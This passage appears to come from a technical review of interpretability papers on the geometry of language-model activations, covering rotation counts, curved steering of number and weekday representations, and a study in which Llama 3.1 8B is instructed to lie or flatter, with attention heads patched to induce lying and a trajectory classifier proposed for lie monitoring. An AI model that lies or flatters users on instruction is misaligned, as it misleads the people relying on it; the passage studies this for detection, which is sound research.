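The researcher could then track the distance between the two paths in all 4,096 dimensions, measure the change in the model's next-word probabilities, and compare both with the effect of a push of the same length in a random direction. Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that such large jumps may not show how the model responds to subtle changes, and suggest adding noise or swapping in activations from other inputs. They also used only one prompt, a line from the film *2001*, so it is unknown how much the result depends on the text.

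### Ten rotations per unit

The same paper reports that single units of the residual stream trace "unstable periodic orbits". For each of the 4,096 units, Fernando and Guitchounts plotted the activation at each reading against its slope, meaning how fast it was changing from one reading to the next. They added up the angles $\Delta\theta_l$ by which the line through these points turned:

$$R = \frac{1}{2\pi}\sum_l \Delta\theta_l$$

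The average was 10.74 rotations over the 64 readings, compared with about zero when the order of the layers was shuffled 1,000 times for each unit.

This control is too weak, because any signal that rises and falls will circle clockwise when its slope is plotted against its value. The point moves right in the upper half of the plot, where the slope is positive, and left in the lower half, where it is negative. Shuffling destroys this relationship. If each activation keeps its original slope in the shuffle, as the result suggests, the average rotation must be zero for any data, because every order of the points is as likely as its reverse, which turns the opposite way.

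A random walk is a fairer comparison. If its steps $\xi$ are independent and follow a bell curve, and the slope at each point is half the difference between its two neighbours, successive segments of the plotted line are

$$\left(\xi_{l+1},\; \tfrac{1}{2}(\xi_{l+2}-\xi_l)\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \left(\xi_{l+2},\; \tfrac{1}{2}(\xi_{l+3}-\xi_{l+1})\right)$$

The two segments share steps in a way that favours clockwise turns, and the average turn is $\pi/(2\sqrt{2})$ radians, or about 64°. A path of 64 points has 62 turns, or 11 rotations. The match with 10.74 may be partly luck, because the steps in Llama grow with depth and are not independent. But the figure is not evidence that the units follow periodic orbits.

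### Truth directions that turn apart

Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, combine full-dimensional metrics with an intervention. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct true and false statements, with a system prompt that told it either to be honest or to lie. For each prompt, they subtracted the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones at each layer. The two resulting directions are nearly parallel in early layers, diverge from about layer 9, and are almost opposite by the late layers.

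PCA plots illustrate the turn, but the measurements use all 4,096 dimensions. The rotation score is the largest drop in cosine similarity from any layer in the first half of the model to any layer in the second half, so it can reach 2. Yang and colleagues compared the observed score with the scores from 10,000 random reassignments of the true and false labels.

| Task | What differs between the two conditions | Prompt variants | Rotation score | $p$-value |
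|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | an instruction to give false answers | 148 | 1.45 | below 0.0001 |
| Sycophancy | an instruction to agree with a user who is wrong | 97 | 1.16 | 0.63 |
| Spatial reasoning | left and right from Bob's seat instead of Alice's | 20 | 1.40 | below 0.0001 |
| Hallucination (control) | questions the model usually gets wrong | 20 | 0.88 | 0.0003 |

The paper counts sycophancy as a clear case of rotation and hallucination as a case without it, but the $p$-values suggest the opposite. The permutation test may be too strict for sycophancy. Random groups usually contain slightly different numbers of true statements, so the difference between the groups can still lie partly along the real truth direction and rotate with it. That wouldn't explain why the control passes. The score is also a maximum over many pairs of layers, so noise alone raises it, which makes a score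 of 0.88 hard to interpret.

Yang and colleagues describe a model that first retrieves the fact and then rotates its representation to follow the instruction. Two fixed directions would give the same measurements. Suppose a layer represents whether the statement is true along a direction $t$, with strength $a$, and the answer it is about to give along a perpendicular direction $s$, with strength $b$. An honest model answers "True" to true statements and a lying one answers "False", so the measured directions are $at + bs$ and $at - bs$. Their cosine similarity is

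$$\cos = \frac{a^2 - b^2}{a^2 + b^2}$$

As the answer forms across the layers, $b$ grows from 0 to $a$ and then to $3a$, and the cosine falls from 1 to 0 and then to −0.8, although neither $t$ nor $s$ rotates. This would also explain why the spatial task looks the same, since Bob's answer is the opposite of Alice's.

The model sometimes answered truthfully when told to lie, and these cases could help to decide between the accounts. If the geometry depended only on the answer, the directions should stay parallel. The rotation score in these cases was 1.03, which is lower than the 1.45 for successful lies but well above zero. This is slight evidence that the instruction affects the geometry apart from the answer, since there were only six prompt variants and noise inflates the score.

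**Patching attention heads.** The attention part of each layer in this model has 32 heads that work side by side. Yang and colleagues ran the honest prompt and replaced the output of selected heads with those heads' average output under lying prompts. They used 20 lying prompts with up to 100 statements each. Most heads had little effect on the answer when replaced alone, but a handful, mainly in layers 13 to 15, had a large effect.

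They then ranked the heads by this effect and replaced the top 1 to 30 at once. The answers shifted towards those of a lying model, and the truth direction turned away from the honest one. Both effects grew as they replaced more heads, while replacing the same number of randomly chosen heads changed almost nothing.

The paper does not conclude that the rotation causes the lie, and says the results suggest "some common cause" of both. Changing a head changes everything computed after it, including the answer and the activations in which the rotation appears. If late layers represent the coming answer, any change that reverses the answer will also reverse the measured direction. The directions also start to separate at about layer 9, several layers before most of the important heads, so those heads can't have caused the start of the rotation.

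To test whether the rotation causes the lying, a researcher could let the heads act as they do under a lying prompt, then restore the honest truth direction in a later layer without changing the rest of the activation. If the model still lied, the rotation would be a by-product.

Yang and colleagues also plotted the layer trajectories of single statements along three chosen directions: one that separates honest from lying instructions, one that separates successful from failed lies, and the truth direction. Failed lies resembled successful lies along the first axis and honest answers along the second. A classifier given these projections distinguished honest answers, successful lies and failed lies with 90% accuracy (chance is 33%), and with 77% accuracy on system prompts it had not seen. Its accuracy was 68% when it was transferred from explicit instructions to role-play, such as a salesperson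 with a reason to mislead. The trajectories therefore contain information about what the model is doing that may be enough for monitoring, but the classifier doesn't show that the model uses these three directions.

### A curve of beliefs about numbers

Other studies change an activation's position along a curve. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. As $\mu$ rises from 300 to 700 with $\sigma$ fixed at 100, the activations trace a smooth curve.

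They then took activations from the last layer for lists with a mean of 300 and pushed them towards those for 700. Standard steering moves along a straight line:

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha\,(\bar h_{700} - \bar h_{300})$$

where $\bar h_{300}$ and $\bar h_{700}$ are average activations and $\alpha = 0.5$ is halfway. By the time the model's predicted mean had reached 500, its predictions had spread far too widely. Sarfati and colleagues also moved the activations along a spline, a smooth curve fitted through the averages for the intermediate means. The predictions then kept a standard deviation much closer to 100 as their mean rose. The evidence is a plot of the predicted mean against the predicted spread. The main text does not specify whether they fitted the spline in all 2,048 dimensions or in a reduced space.

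The widening is a real finding, since exact bell curves would not have produced it. In the last layer, apart from a final rescaling, the logarithms of the probabilities are a linear function of the activation. Averaging the logarithms of two bell curves with the same width gives

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\frac{(x-300)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{(x-700)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right] = -\frac{(x-500)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

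which is a bell curve around 500 with the width unchanged. The straight line must therefore fail because of how this model departs from the ideal, probably by giving too much probability to numbers far from the mean.

In another experiment, Sarfati and colleagues switched the source of the numbers from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700 partway through a list. The model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, but its predictions first became much wider and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. The model therefore also leaves the curve for $\sigma = 100$ when it changes its own estimate. Wide predictions are normal for this model, which complicates the paper's description of the straight path as leaving the data manifold. The spline is better only for changing the mean and nothing else.

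Sarfati and colleagues also tried steering with linear probes trained to recognise each mean. Moving along the difference between the probes for 300 and 700 again widened the predictions. Blending the probes for intermediate means kept the width steady, but only between about 300 and 500. The curve is therefore useful for control over part of its range, in a task with known parameters. They note that extending the method to ordinary language will be harder because continuous parameters are difficult to identify there.

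### Around the week instead of across it

Wurgaft and colleagues applied the same idea to concepts with a natural order, using questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B for all questions with the same answer, and fitted their curve in a space of 64 principal components. The paper's three-dimensional plots are only views of that curve.

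The route matters because, if the seven days are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, the straight line from Tuesday to Friday passes 0.22 from the centre.

| Halfway from Tuesday to Friday | Distance to Wednesday and Thursday | Distance to Tuesday and Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Around the circle | 0.45 | 1.25 |

On the straight line, the days in between are barely closer than the two end days. Along this line, the model's probability jumped from one end day to the other without passing steadily through Wednesday and Thursday, and it sometimes moved to unrelated words. Along the curve, it moved from each day to the next.

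To measure this, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve to the model's ordinary output probabilities. At 50 points along each route, they computed the distance from the resulting output $p$ to the nearest point $q$ on that second curve:

$$D(p,q) = -\log\sum_i\sqrt{p_i q_i}$$

The sum inside the logarithm measures the overlap between the two distributions and equals 1 when they are identical. The table gives each route's total distance and the average overlap per point that this distance implies.

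| Task | Total, curve | Total, straight line | Overlap, curve | Overlap, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.993 | 0.982 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.993 | 0.978 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.953 | 0.870 |
| Ages from 10 to 100 | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.901 | 0.764 |

The curve reduces the total distance by a factor of about 2.8 on average. The practical difference is small for weekdays and months, because even the straight line stays close to normal outputs most of the way, but it is much larger for ages.

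The intervention also replaces the whole activation on the straight route, but only the 64 components on the curved route, where it keeps the rest of the prompt's own activation. This difference could favour the curved route, but it probably doesn't explain that route's advantage. The weekday task has only 49 questions and the letter task 48. If the components came from those questions alone, 64 would capture all the variation among them, leaving nothing prompt-specific to keep. Yet the curved route's advantage in these two tasks is about as large as in the others.

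A more serious limitation is that the spline passes through the average activation for every answer, while the straight line passes through only the two at its ends. Any path through the average activation for Wednesday should make the model answer "Wednesday" at that point, whatever the path's shape elsewhere. A better baseline would join the averages for Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday and Friday with straight segments. If this worked as well as the spline, the result would support the order of the days but not the smooth curve between them.

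Wurgaft and colleagues partly answered this objection by also running the test in reverse. They chose a path through the output probabilities and searched for activations that would produce it, starting from the straight line and adjusting 32 components. The search moved towards the activation curve without using any information about where the curve lay. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match with the curve, the solutions scored 0.75 to 0.78 for weekdays, months and letters, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for the straight line. For ages, they scored only 0.47, compared with 0.24 for the straight line.

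The paper extends the method to a small video model that predicts the next frame of a car in a valley. Here the curve lies in the full activation space, which has only 64 dimensions. Distances along it correlate at 0.996 with distances between the model's "outputs", but this is weak evidence because the paper computes those outputs from distances between activations. The decoded frames are better evidence. They show the car moving smoothly up the hill when the activations follow the curve, and a car that is blurred or hard to recognize when they follow the straight line.

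### From a working curve to a two-dimensional picture

The weekday experiment shows that Llama's answers respond to where an activation lies along a curve in up to 64 dimensions, but not that the two or three plotted coordinates are enough to produce this effect. Testing that would require moving the activation around the circle in those coordinates alone while keeping every other component fixed. If the answers changed accordingly, the plotted coordinates would be enough. Otherwise, the circle might only accompany changes in components that the plot omits.

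A successful intervention would also be specific to its layer. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a late layer so that the geometry would be complete, but layer 28 is close to the end of a 32-layer model, where activations already resemble the answer. They note that all their experiments manipulate the answer itself, and that changing an intermediate quantity the model uses to compute something else remains to be done. Testing a claim about an attractor or a sequence of stages in the middle layers would require this harder kind of intervention.

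PCA makes these tests possible because each point on its plot corresponds to a specific change in the activation. CEBRA learns only an encoder, so it cannot convert a point back into an activation. Many activations can map to the same point, so a researcher testing a loop on a CEBRA plot would first have to choose which activations to insert, for example by training a decoder or using real activations from other passages. The result would then depend on that choice as well as on the loop.
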